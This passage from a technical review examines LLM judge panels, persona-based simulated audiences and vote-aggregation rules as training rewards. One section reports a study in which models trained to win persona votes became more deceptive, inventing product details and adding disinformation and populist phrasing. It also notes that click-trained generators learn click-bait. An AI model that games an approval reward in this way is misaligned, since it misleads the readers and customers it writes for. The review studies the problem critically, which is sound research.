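| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
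| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched the panel on MNLI and clearly beat it elsewhere. RewardBench is the most relevant benchmark for a tournament because its judges compared two answers to a prompt, using the pairwise instructions from MT-Bench. The panel was far more accurate on this task, but its errors were even more strongly correlated. Position bias may explain part of that correlation, since all nine judges favored the answer shown first. But the correlation was nearly as high on the inference tasks, which do not pair two texts in this way.

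Ambiguous items could explain some of the shared errors, because nine judges may all choose the slightly less popular answer when people are split. But the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on MNLI items where at least 80 percent of people agreed. Human labels were more independent. Kohli estimated that ten of them amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset.

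Most of the benefit came from the first few jurors. On MNLI, three jurors supplied 1.69 effective votes on average and five supplied 1.96, which is 90 percent of what all nine supplied. In a round-robin among eight stories, with each pair judged in both orders, three jurors need 168 calls per prompt and nine need 504, so tripling the calls would add about half an effective vote.

Much larger panels do no better. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 judges evaluate items from the same three sources and found that the panel had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. Another panel of 32, which decided whether online comments were toxic, had 1.68.

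Choosing jurors from different companies helped only slightly. In Kohli's panel, two models from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for two models from different families. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the seven judges together had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than an average set of seven from the same panel. This was because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

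Kohli then tried weighting the votes to improve the result. One method, Dawid-Skene, estimates each judge's typical errors from patterns of agreement among the judges, without using the correct answers. Another weights judges by their measured accuracy. Neither closed more than 11 percent of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent judges on any dataset. A third method, which gives less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed 21 percent of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7 to 86.2 percent. Weighting can give better judges more influence, but it can't produce the right answer when all nine judges are wrong.

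### Whether a jury beats its best member

Verga and colleagues, who reported the earlier result in favor of panels, used a different baseline. They mainly compared their panel of three small models with GPT-4, which was not a member, though Kohli describes the baseline as the average individual judge. Their results for the individual members allow a stricter comparison. By Cohen's kappa, the panel beat its best member by only 0.014 on Natural Questions and 0.004 on TriviaQA, and lost to it on HotpotQA. Its lead was larger in ranking chat models, with a correlation of 0.917 against 0.883 for its two best members.

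The panel's win over GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence for the value of voting, since individual members beat GPT-4 too. The panel usually had only a small advantage over its own best member. The members were similar in ability, which helps a vote. Their scores on Natural Questions ranged only from 0.726 to 0.749. On Kohli's SNLI items, by contrast, the best judge did far better than the majority, and weaker judges often outvoted it. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a study of panels that choose among answers to reasoning problems, also found that voting does not beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. In that study, three or four models from different families were enough to get the full benefit of a panel.

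Later results are mixed. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested judges on human preferences between chatbot answers that contain advertising. A judge could choose either answer or a tie. The majority vote of eight judges agreed with people about as often as the best single judge did (47.9 versus 48.1 percent in one condition, 50.4 versus 50.3 percent in the other). Another judge, with only 8 billion parameters but trained on human preferences, beat the majority in both conditions, with 50.5 and 55.8 percent.

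Voting did better on checks with clearer standards. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), three models voted on whether content broke a platform's rules. The majority vote came closer to a trained human reviewer's accuracy than the best individual model did. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that a majority vote of five judges separated right from wrong answers better than any single judge did, although the jury still had a blind spot that its members shared.

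A developer who knows which judge is best for a task may do just as well with that judge alone. But finding the best judge requires human labels, which may not exist for a new kind of story. In that case, a jury protects against choosing a poor judge. Verga and colleagues showed this on HotpotQA by comparing each judge's accuracy figures for different models with those of human annotators. The differences had a standard deviation of 6.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 2.2 for the panel.

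### Repeated samples, different prompts and different models

Jurors can be repeated calls to one model, the same model with different prompts, or different models. These choices remove different errors. A simple way to see this is to divide a juror's error into a part that all models share, a part peculiar to its own model, and random variation from call to call. If the three parts are independent of one another, a jury of M models, each called n times, has the error variance

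$$\sigma^2_{\text{shared}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{call}}}{Mn}$$

Suppose the three variances are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The first is close to the correlation Kohli measured, and the other two are invented for the example.

| Jury | Total votes | Error variance | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, called once | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| One model, called nine times | 9 | 0.82 | 1.2 |
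| Three models, each called once | 3 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| Nine models, each called once | 9 | 0.47 | 2.1 |

With these numbers, a jury of three different models is more reliable than nine calls to the same model. Repeated calls give a more precise estimate of that model's usual verdict, but they don't correct the mistakes it makes consistently.

Repeated calls to the same model can be useful. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared using GPT-4o's most probable score with averaging all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. The average is roughly what a very large number of repeated calls would give. With step-by-step reasoning, averaging raised accuracy from 85.1 to 87.4 percent on RewardBench and from 81.9 to 83.6 percent on MT-Bench. Some of this gain may come from having fewer ties, because averages are rarely identical.

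Giving judges different prompts removes errors that depend on the wording or layout of the instructions. For example, a prompt that lists the criteria in another order may undo the effect of whichever criterion came first. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels, and raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. The panel had between 2.15 and 2.18 effective votes each time. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, with a correlation of 0.456, and reduced the panel's accuracy from 72.0 to 69.2 percent. All nine judges received the same new prompt in each test, so the results show that the correlation was not specific to one prompt, but they do not measure how well a jury with mixed prompts would work.

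Li and colleagues came closer to testing a mixture. They replaced one judge's answers at a time with those it gave when the options were in a different order, leaving the other judges unchanged. Many answers changed, but the new ones were still more closely related to the other judges' errors than random changes would have been. In 37 of 91 cases, the replacement made the panel's errors more alike. Reordering the options therefore adds little independence, at least on these classification tasks. Personas change the prompt more, by assigning each juror different tastes.

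Using different models as jurors removes preferences specific to one model. *Who Judges Matters* used judges from four families of open models and found that changing the mix of families could decide the winner. Other mixes changed 18.5 percent of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel balanced across families. Some of these changes occurred because judges favored texts from their own family, which would matter little if one model wrote all the texts being compared.

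### What averages out during training

In an evaluation, a random mistake in judging a text stays in that text's result. Training combines the results of thousands of texts into one set of model weights, so random mistakes can cancel out.

In 10,000 comparisons between stories that end on a moral and equally good stories that do not, a jury that makes only random mistakes will usually give the stories with a moral within one percentage point of 50 percent of the wins. Training updates will sometimes make morals slightly more common and sometimes slightly less, with no steady direction. If the jury prefers morals enough to give those stories 55 percent of the wins, their share will stay near 55 percent even after 10,000 comparisons, and the updates will keep making morals more common.

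Adding training prompts therefore provides much of the benefit of extra calls to the same judge. It does not reduce a preference that appears on every prompt, whether that preference is specific to one judge or shared by all models. A developer who trains with a single judge gets the full effect of that judge's peculiarities. Adding two unrelated models to the jury can dilute that effect, but sampling the same judge two more times cannot.

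Random errors still make the reward less able to separate good stories from bad ones. If a judge reverses 20 percent of its verdicts at random, a story that deserves to win 80 percent of its comparisons wins only 68 percent. A training run has a limited number of updates, so some of this noise remains in the finished model.

The argument is a reason to spend a fixed budget on a few dissimilar judges before paying for many votes from similar ones. Li and colleagues found a comparable result outside training when they examined every possible panel of five and of seven from their 32 judges, on four datasets. The five or seven judges with the highest individual accuracy never formed the best panel. Replacing at most two of them raised the majority's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and increased a measure of the panel's error diversity by 25 to 56 percent. The judges removed were among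 the top six in individual accuracy but made largely the same mistakes as one another, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd.

The gains in accuracy are small, and finding those panels required human labels. No one appears to have compared differently composed juries as the reward in a tournament, so the argument for diverse juries in that setting relies on the statistics of repeated errors and on these evaluation results.

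### Weighted, selected and distilled juries

A judge may be good at one kind of text and poor at another, but equal votes don't account for this. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose a new jury for each text from a pool of ten judges. For each judge, they trained a small statistical model that used features such as the text's length, topic and readability to predict when the judge's score would be close to a human expert's. They picked the judges predicted to be most reliable for that text and weighted their scores by those predictions.

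The researchers tested the method on summaries and on answers based on retrieved documents, using pointwise scores. The selected juries' scores for whether an answer was supported by its documents had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human scores, compared with 0.63 for the best single judge, 0.58 for the plain average of all ten judges, and 0.65 for a fixed weighted average. In a separate test, results improved as juries grew to somewhere between five and eight judges, then declined slightly. Kohli's figures would suggest a smaller jury, but here the extra judges were those the system predicted would be reliable on that particular text.

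The method transferred only partly to subjects missing from its training data. This would be a problem in reinforcement learning, because the trained model's writing changes over time. A predictor fitted to early stories may be wrong about which jurors to trust on later ones.

Another approach keeps the jury fixed and trains a model to combine its scores. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with ten judges, each instructed to score one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or creativity. A small neural network learned to predict an overall preference from the ten scores. It explained 57.8 percent of the variation in the target scores, compared with 49.8 percent for the plain average and 35.3 percent for the best single judge.

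Only 3.4 points of the improvement could matter for GRPO, because a linear adjustment fitted to the same data already explained 54.4 percent, and GRPO ignores such stretching and shifting of the rewards. The target scores also came from a language model playing 14 personas, such as a child, a professor and a chief executive. If the judges and that model share a mistaken preference, the network learns to reproduce it, and reproducing it raises the test score.

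A third option is to train one judge to imitate a panel, which avoids running several models for every verdict. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models compare pairs of chatbot answers independently, discuss their disagreements, and pass unresolved cases to a final judge. They kept about 8,500 discussions whose final verdict matched a human's. A 14-billion-parameter model learned to write such a discussion itself, including every speaker's part, before giving its verdict. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct verdicts and for discussions in which a changed position led to the correct verdict.

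On JudgeBench, a test with difficult pairs of answers, this judge was right 74.5 percent of the time, while the best comparison model, which has 70 billion parameters, was right 67.1 percent of the time. The judge chose correctly in both orders of the answers on 68.0 percent of pairs, compared with 53.0 percent for the larger model.

These results do not mean that the judge acquired the independence of a panel, because one set of weights generates all the speakers' parts and their errors may be closely related. The human labels were also important because they were used to filter out discussions that reached the wrong verdict, which an ordinary vote cannot do. The small judge in *LLMAdBench* likewise beat its eight competitors after training on human preferences. Where human labels exist, using them to train one judge may be more valuable than adding several untrained jurors.

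### Training runs with several judge models

No published training run appears to have used pairwise verdicts from several judge models as its reward. The runs that reward win rates, including those of Liu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, use a single judge. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) did the same for software agents, with one judge comparing every pair of attempts at a task and choosing the safer attempt in each pair. The researchers preferred comparisons because their pointwise judge could only label an attempt appropriate or inappropriate, and GRPO got no training signal when every attempt in a group received the same label.

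Some projects used several models as judges but gave them pointwise scoring tasks. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) had three judges score answers to questions about financial regulation, and kept a pair only if all three preferred the same answer and at least one saw a large difference. This left 359 pairs, about 17 percent of the total, for training with direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed collection of preferred and rejected texts. The jury did not judge new answers as the model changed.

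*Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel* (2025) describes a setup closer to a tournament, in which several models that can interpret images answered the same questions and scored one another's answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities. In one version, the judge saw other answers for comparison, but the reward was still a numerical score rather than a win rate.

The most informative experiment is the training study *Judging the Judges*, which used pairs of judges throughout GRPO training. Its judges scored medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria. The researchers trained the same small model with different rewards and tested it on HealthBench, a collection of medical questions, where the untrained model scored 0.257:

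| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, without strong disagreements | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, without strong disagreements | 0.364 |

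Simply averaging the two judges' ratings did worse than using DeepSeek alone, much as adding a weaker juror can make a vote less accurate. Results were better when the software set aside answers on which the ratings differed by more than 1.2 points on a five-point scale. It gave each of these answers the average reward of the rest of its group, so the answer's advantage was zero and it did not affect the update.

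A judge that puts all its probability on one rating gets a confidence weight of 1, and one that splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4 gets a weight of 0.5. If the first judge's rating is 4 and the second's average is 3, the combined rating is (4 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5, or about 3.7. Weighting alone did not beat the best single judge.

The evidence for dropping disagreements is less solid than the table suggests. The researchers tried several thresholds with Gemini and DeepSeek on 1,000 HealthBench questions. The model scored 0.314 without any dropping, 0.330 when about 5 percent of answers were dropped, and 0.273 when only 2 percent were. Removing so few answers should not do that much harm, which suggests that results vary considerably from run to run. On science questions, where the researchers repeated the training five times, the model scored 0.412 with the best pair of judges and 0.406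 with the best single judge, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Dropping the cases on which two judges disagree leaves their shared errors in place and discards cases in which one judge identified a real fault that the other missed. In fiction, an unusual story might divide the judges more often than a conventional one, and the filter would then leave the trained model with less to learn from its more original attempts.

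## Jurors with personas as a simulated audience

One model can simulate every member of a jury if each prompt begins with a description of a different person. This description, called a persona, may be a short biography or a demographic profile that lists age, education and income. The jurors share the same model weights and differ only in their prompts.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used both biographies and demographic profiles as personas. They prompted the model to role-play a character and pick which of two texts that character would choose. One biography describes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who lives in Kansas and would do anything to help her friends, and one demographic profile describes a 27-year-old man in a city, with little education and a low income.

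### Estimating quality and predicting an audience

A developer may want such a jury to find the better text or to predict how readers will react. Suppose 12 of 20 jurors prefer story X to story Y. If the aim is to find the better story, and X is better, eight jurors made a mistake and a vote of 20 to 0 would have been an improvement. If the aim is to predict an audience in which 60 percent of readers prefer X, the vote of 12 to 8 is exactly right, and a vote of 20 to 0 would be badly wrong even though it has the same winner.

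*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives an example of how much an average can hide. Four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a Reddit comment on a five-point scale. Two men chose the second-lowest rating and two chose the middle one. Two women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle rating, and one found it very offensive. Both groups had the same mean, but an editor could tell only from the women's ratings that the comment might badly upset someone.

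The two aims also need different tests. A developer can check a quality estimate against experts or a known answer, but has to check an audience prediction against real readers' choices, including how many of them chose the less popular text.

### Training on the votes of twenty personas

El and Zou's experiment, published in October 2025, trained models to win over a simulated audience. It covered sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 source documents for training and another 1,024 for testing. The training worked as follows:

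1. The trained model, either Qwen3-8B or Llama 3.1 8B, reads a source document, such as a product description. It writes some reasoning and then a message for the audience. Its instructions are to be persuasive while staying true to the source.
2. It repeats this for the same document, which gives two competing messages.
3. GPT-4o-mini plays 20 personas. For each one, it reads both messages, writes down the character's thoughts about them and votes for one.
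4. A program keeps the message that most personas preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discards the other message.
5. The trained model learns to reproduce what the program kept.

This method is called rejection fine-tuning. El and Zou also tried text feedback, which also trains the model to predict what all 20 personas wrote about the two messages. Unlike a vote, which applies to a whole message, a written comment can identify the sentence that persuaded a customer.

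Each document has only two competing messages, so there is one pairing instead of a round-robin. A win by 11 votes to 9 counts as much as a win by 20 to 0, so the training does not reflect how divided the audience was. The losing message also has no direct effect on the update, whereas GRPO would make it less probable.

### The gains in approval

El and Zou measured success by having the simulated audience compare messages from the trained and untrained models on the test documents. The table gives the trained model's win rate in percent, where 50 would mean no improvement:

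| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.1 | 50.5 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Elections | 52.4 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Social media | 55.4 | 57.5 | 52.8 | 52.4 |

A survey also tested one of these results on people. Its 38 valid respondents chose between sales pitches for 49 products, written by the untrained Llama model and the one trained with text feedback. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, very close to the simulated 55.9 percent.

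The match is encouraging, but it covers one model and one task. El and Zou's significance test also treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so it overstates how certain the result is.

### The rise in deception and disinformation

To look for side effects, El and Zou gave GPT-4o each source document and message, along with a question about one kind of harm. The sales question drew on the US ban on deceptive trade practices. For disinformation, GPT-4o had to say whether the message contained numbers or other quantitative claims that were missing from the source. The other questions covered populist phrases such as "take back" and encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts. The table shows the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged, averaged over three runs of each check:

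| Type of harm | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
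| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The harms increased after training in every row for both models, except for disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which decreased. El and Zou checked 100 of GPT-4o's answers by hand and mostly agreed with them, though GPT-4o missed several cases of unsafe encouragement.

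The clearest increase was in the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation, which rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent with text feedback, or about 32 more posts out of 1,024. In one case, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post said 80.

Other increases are much weaker evidence. El and Zou's abstract reports a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. This is Llama's increase from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. Three runs of the same check on the untrained model's pitches gave 1.76, 2.54 and 2.54 percent, so the increase is smaller than the variation between runs. The abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3 percent gain in sales that came from the other training method. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

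El and Zou repeated the experiment with demographic profiles. The gains in approval were mostly larger, but the side effects were less consistent. Averaged over both models and both training methods, populism rose by 19.3 percent and misrepresentation by 18.0 percent, while election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7 percent.

The increase in disinformation in Qwen's posts is also smaller in this version, at 77 percent instead of 189, but only because the untrained model's rate was higher. GPT-4o flagged 4.79 percent of posts from the model trained with text feedback in both versions, compared with 2.70 percent of the untrained model's posts in this version and 1.66 percent in the other. The audience has no influence on what an untrained model writes, so the relative increases depend heavily on a small and unstable baseline.

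El and Zou do not report a run in which the program chose the winning messages at random, which would show how much of the increase comes from fine-tuning itself rather than from the audience's preferences. They also do not report a run in which the audience had no personas, so the experiment does not show whether the personas mattered.

### Whether personas add independent views

When one model plays twenty personas, they all share any mistake the model makes regardless of persona. Kohli tested reworded prompts but not personas, so those results do not show how many effective votes a jury of personas has.

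Personas help to predict an audience only if they disagree about the same texts, and in the same direction, as the people they represent. To improve an estimate of quality, they have to correct one another's mistakes. Disagreement alone doesn't show that personas are useful, because jurors who each tossed a coin would also disagree, and their votes would be independent but worthless.

*SLMJury* (2026) found that personas could make judges less accurate on questions with a right answer. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to be lenient lowered its accuracy by 10.2 percentage points. Asking Phi-4-mini, another small model, to be strict lowered its accuracy from 87.6 to 75.7 percent when it reasoned at length. The accuracy of stronger judges hardly changed, although they may still have made different mistakes with each persona.

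### The persona audit on images

In *Agreement Is Not Fidelity* (November 2026), Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad compared a persona audience with a persona-free panel. They used three collections of photographs and paintings that people had already rated. For every human rating, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct rated the same image with a persona based on the human rater's recorded profile. The persona-free panel gave the same number of ratings, but its prompt asked how a typical viewer would rate the image.

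The model used only a narrow part of the rating scale, so the researchers fitted a correction to human ratings of half the images and applied it to the other half. The table shows the average error in predicting an image's mean human rating, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Images | With personas | Without personas |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, PARA collection | 0.062 | 0.056 |
| Photographs, EVA collection | 0.063 | 0.061 |
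| Paintings, LAPIS collection | 0.073 | 0.079 |

Personas did slightly worse on photographs and slightly better on paintings, though for paintings the two prompts also differed in other ways. Correcting the scale had a much larger effect, cutting the persona audience's error by 42 to 66 percent. Every persona gave the same score on 42 to 53 percent of the photographs, so for those photographs a panel of about 30 viewers provided no more information than a single viewer.

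The simulated audience also predicted group differences poorly. People with a strong interest in art generally rate paintings higher, and the personas reproduced part of this gap. They reproduced almost none of its variation from painting to painting, though that variation had no stable pattern in the human ratings either. In the EVA collection, the personas' differences by age and photographic experience were the opposite of those between real groups.

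Even so, the written comments differed between personas. A simple classifier could often recover an EVA persona's photographic experience from its comments, although the scores reversed the real differences between experience levels. Therefore, even if the written thoughts in El and Zou's experiment fit the character well, they do not prove that the votes are realistic.

The audit tested one small vision model that always gave its most probable answer and scored each image separately, so its error figures are weak evidence about how a current model would compare two stories. Its finding about people is more likely to carry over. Statistical predictions based on a viewer's full profile could not explain how that viewer's ratings departed from the average, but the viewer's ratings of other images explained 18 to 31 percent of the variation. Occhipinti and colleagues cite earlier work on text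 in which people's past judgments also predicted their ratings better than demographic labels did.

### Personas compared with real readers of text

The closest test on text uses headlines from Upworthy, a news site that showed different visitors different headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks. In *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, Maiorano (2026) selected 190 of these experiments that had a clear winner. A panel of ten personas and a single generic reader each gave every headline 30 scores for how likely they were to click.

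| Model | Personas chose the most-clicked headline | Generic reader chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39.1% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% | 61.7% |

The generic reader kept its lead after Maiorano excluded a period in which Upworthy may not have assigned headlines randomly. The result applies to one set of ten personas, and the personas did better in a less controlled comparison on Reddit titles. Still, the generic reader's advantage is large, and both panels had the same number of scores.

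Occhipinti and colleagues found a possible reason why demographic personas fail. They had 23 open models rate the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. Without a persona, the models' ratings were closest to those of White, college-educated people. Adding a persona tended to move the ratings closer to those of majority groups but further from those of minority groups, especially for offensiveness.

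A profile can also make a simulated group nearly unanimous when the real group is divided. For the Reddit comment that divided the four women, Llama 70B with a woman's profile assigned 84 percent probability to "not offensive at all" and almost none to "very offensive". Twenty jurors with that profile would vote almost identically, and the simulated audience would not represent the reader who took offense.

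### Judges with a trained character

Training can also build a character into a model's weights. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (November 2026), Garg had models trained to have different characters score the same stories. The scores depended on the judge's character, but judges only slightly favored stories by models that shared their character or model family.

This experiment is closer to judging fiction than the image audit is, but it used scores instead of pairwise votes. A persona that gives every story an extra point would not affect a tournament or GRPO. A persona matters only if it changes which story wins, and that change might reflect a real difference in taste or just another bias.

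### A misleading text that readers prefer

An example from El and Zou shows how audience approval can differ from quality. A product description for a watch case did not mention the case's material. After training with text feedback, the model wrote a pitch that praised the case's "soft and flexible silicone material". Shoppers may well prefer that pitch to an honest one because it is more specific.

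Suppose that 60 percent of real shoppers would choose the pitch with the invented claim, and that each juror independently has the same 60 percent chance of choosing it. That pitch wins a majority about 76 percent of the time with 20 jurors and about 98 percent of the time with 101. The jury models the audience accurately, and the better it predicts the shoppers' choice, the more reliably training rewards the invented claim.

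El and Zou's simulated customers saw the two pitches but not the original product description, so they could not tell that the silicone was invented. The human survey also asked only which pitch would make people more likely to buy.

A developer could show the jurors the original description, but then they would simulate well-informed shoppers instead of ordinary ones. The developer could instead keep the audience as it is, have a separate judge check each message against its source, and give no reward to messages that fail. El and Zou suggest using such checks during training, but warn that individual checks cannot catch every kind of harm. The same problem arises with a research report that contains an invented statistic, but not with a detective story, because its readers want it to mislead them.

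### What a more faithful audience model would fix

A developer can use records of what readers did instead of guesses about them. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) tested this on 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines. When they asked Qwen3-8B which headline it would click, it picked the more popular one 53.7 percent of the time, barely better than chance. After they trained it on clicks from earlier headlines, it was right 86.5 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, reached 72.1 percent without such training.

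Training on clicks corrected some of the model's errors about readers. For example, the untrained model favored headlines phrased as questions, even though they got fewer clicks. The method also improved predictions of likes on short videos. But it depends on whether the text drives the behavior, and no model given only text could predict watch time much better than chance.

An audience model trained in this way could reduce stereotyping and predict how many readers will prefer each text, if the records cover that audience. But it would not make the audience's choices good. Jung and An point out that readers may dislike click-bait and still click on it. A text generator rewarded for predicted clicks would therefore learn to write click-bait, and more accurate predictions would make it better at this.

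The choice of record determines what kind of text the model learns to write. Sales figures would reward the silicone pitch, while returns and complaints would count against it once customers had received the product. For fiction, the LitBench judges trained on Reddit upvotes would likewise reward stories that appeal to that forum's users.

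## Turning votes into win rates and rewards

Once a jury has voted on every pair of texts in a group, a program has to reduce the votes to one reward per text. It can count the pairings each text won or the individual votes each text received. These two counts sometimes put different texts first, so the choice between them can change which text the model learns to imitate.

### Majority win rate and vote share

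Suppose that k jurors compare every pair in a group of G texts, and that v_ij of them prefer text i to text j. The majority win rate of text i is the share of its pairings in which most jurors preferred it:

$$W_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} m_{ij}$$

Here m_ij is 1 if more than half of the jurors preferred text i, ½ if they split evenly, and 0 otherwise. The vote share of text i is the share of all votes in its pairings that went to it:

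$$V_i = \frac{1}{k\,(G-1)}\sum_{j \neq i} v_{ij}$$

Voting theorists call ranking by majority wins Copeland's method. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Ramon Llull, who proposed it for elections in the 13th century. Ranking by vote share is equivalent to Borda's method if each juror's verdicts form a consistent ranking. In Borda's method, each juror gives a text one point for every text ranked below it, which equals the number of pairwise votes the text would get from that juror.

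With a single judge, the two formulas give the same number if the judge gives one verdict per pair. They also agree if it judges each pair twice, with the texts in opposite orders, and a split counts as half a win. The formulas can differ only with three or more votes per pair, so the choice between them doesn't affect most published training runs.

Even with a strong judge, the text with the highest win rate is often not the one that experts would choose. To select translations, Wu and colleagues had one LLM judge compare eight translations of each passage in a round-robin, with each pair judged in both orders. Each verdict added a point to the winner's score and subtracted one from the loser's, which ranks texts in the same order as a vote share. With Gemini 3.5 Flash or GPT-5.4 as the judge, the top-ranked translation was the one that human experts had scored highest for 18 to 22 percent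 of passages translated into Chinese and 36 to 37 percent of those translated into Russian. Guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time.

### Five jurors and four texts

The two rules disagree in this example, in which five jurors rank four texts:

| Number of jurors | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | A, B, D, C |
| 2 | B, C, D, A |

Three jurors put A first, so A wins each of its pairings by three votes to two. B beats both C and D by five votes to none, and C beats D by four to one. GRPO turns these results into the following advantages:

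| Text | Majority win rate | Advantage | Vote share | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | +1.34 | 0.60 | +0.45 |
| B | 0.67 | +0.45 | 0.80 | +1.34 |
| C | 0.33 | −0.45 | 0.40 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.00 | −1.34 | 0.20 | −1.34 |

Majority win rates reinforce A three times as strongly as B, and vote shares reinforce B three times as strongly as A.

Text A is divisive. Three jurors rank it first and two rank it last, while every juror ranks B first or second. Majority win rates favor a divisive text only if it gets more than half the votes in its pairings. If the juror who ranked the texts A, B, D, C switches to B, C, D, A, then A loses every pairing by two votes to three. Its majority win rate drops from 1 to 0, but its vote share drops only from 0.60 to 0.40. A bold story that 40 percent of jurors love and the rest dislike therefore scores higher with vote shares.

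Rounding each pairing to a win or a loss doesn't make the reward less noisy either. Suppose five independent jurors each prefer the better of two texts 70 percent of the time. The better text then gets 0.70 of the votes on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20. It wins the majority 84 percent of the time, so its rounded reward averages 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.37. Rounding increases its average lead over one half from 0.20 to 0.34, but increases the noise by a slightly larger factor. GRPO rescales the rewards anyway, so the larger lead is no advantage in itself.

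### Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings

A program can also fit a rating to each text, choosing the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. The Bradley-Terry model, which Christiano and colleagues used for their reward model, works in this way. Elo ratings express the same idea on the scale used in chess. In *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025) give the predicted chance that i beats j as

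$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

where r_i and r_j are the two ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

For the four texts above, the best-fitting ratings are about +195 for B, +61 for A, −61 for C and −195 for D. Used as GRPO rewards, these ratings give B an advantage of 1.35 and A an advantage of 0.43, almost the same as vote shares do. When every pair gets the same number of votes, fitted ratings always rank the texts by total votes. The ratings predict that a juror will prefer A to B only 32 percent of the time, although three of the five jurors did.

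Lanctot and colleagues regard this as a weakness of Elo. In their example, two voters rank three options A, B, C and three voters rank them C, A, B. A majority of three to two prefers C to each of the other options, which makes C a Condorcet winner. But A gets a higher Elo rating because it receives seven pairwise votes and C receives only six. Their method looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes, which puts a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists. For the five jurors and four texts, that ranking is A, B, C, D, and it contradicts seven of the 30 votes.

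Ratings are more useful when texts are matched against different opponents, because a win over a strong text raises a rating more than a win over a weak one. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Elo ratings from an incomplete tournament. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and a program drew four random opponents for each answer. A 32-billion-parameter judge reasoned about each match and picked a winner, and the resulting ratings became the GRPO rewards.

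This makes 32 matches, more than the 28 in a full round-robin, so the design saves matches only compared with judging every pair in both orders. If each answer draws four different opponents, about 23 of the 28 pairs meet on average, and about nine of those meet twice.

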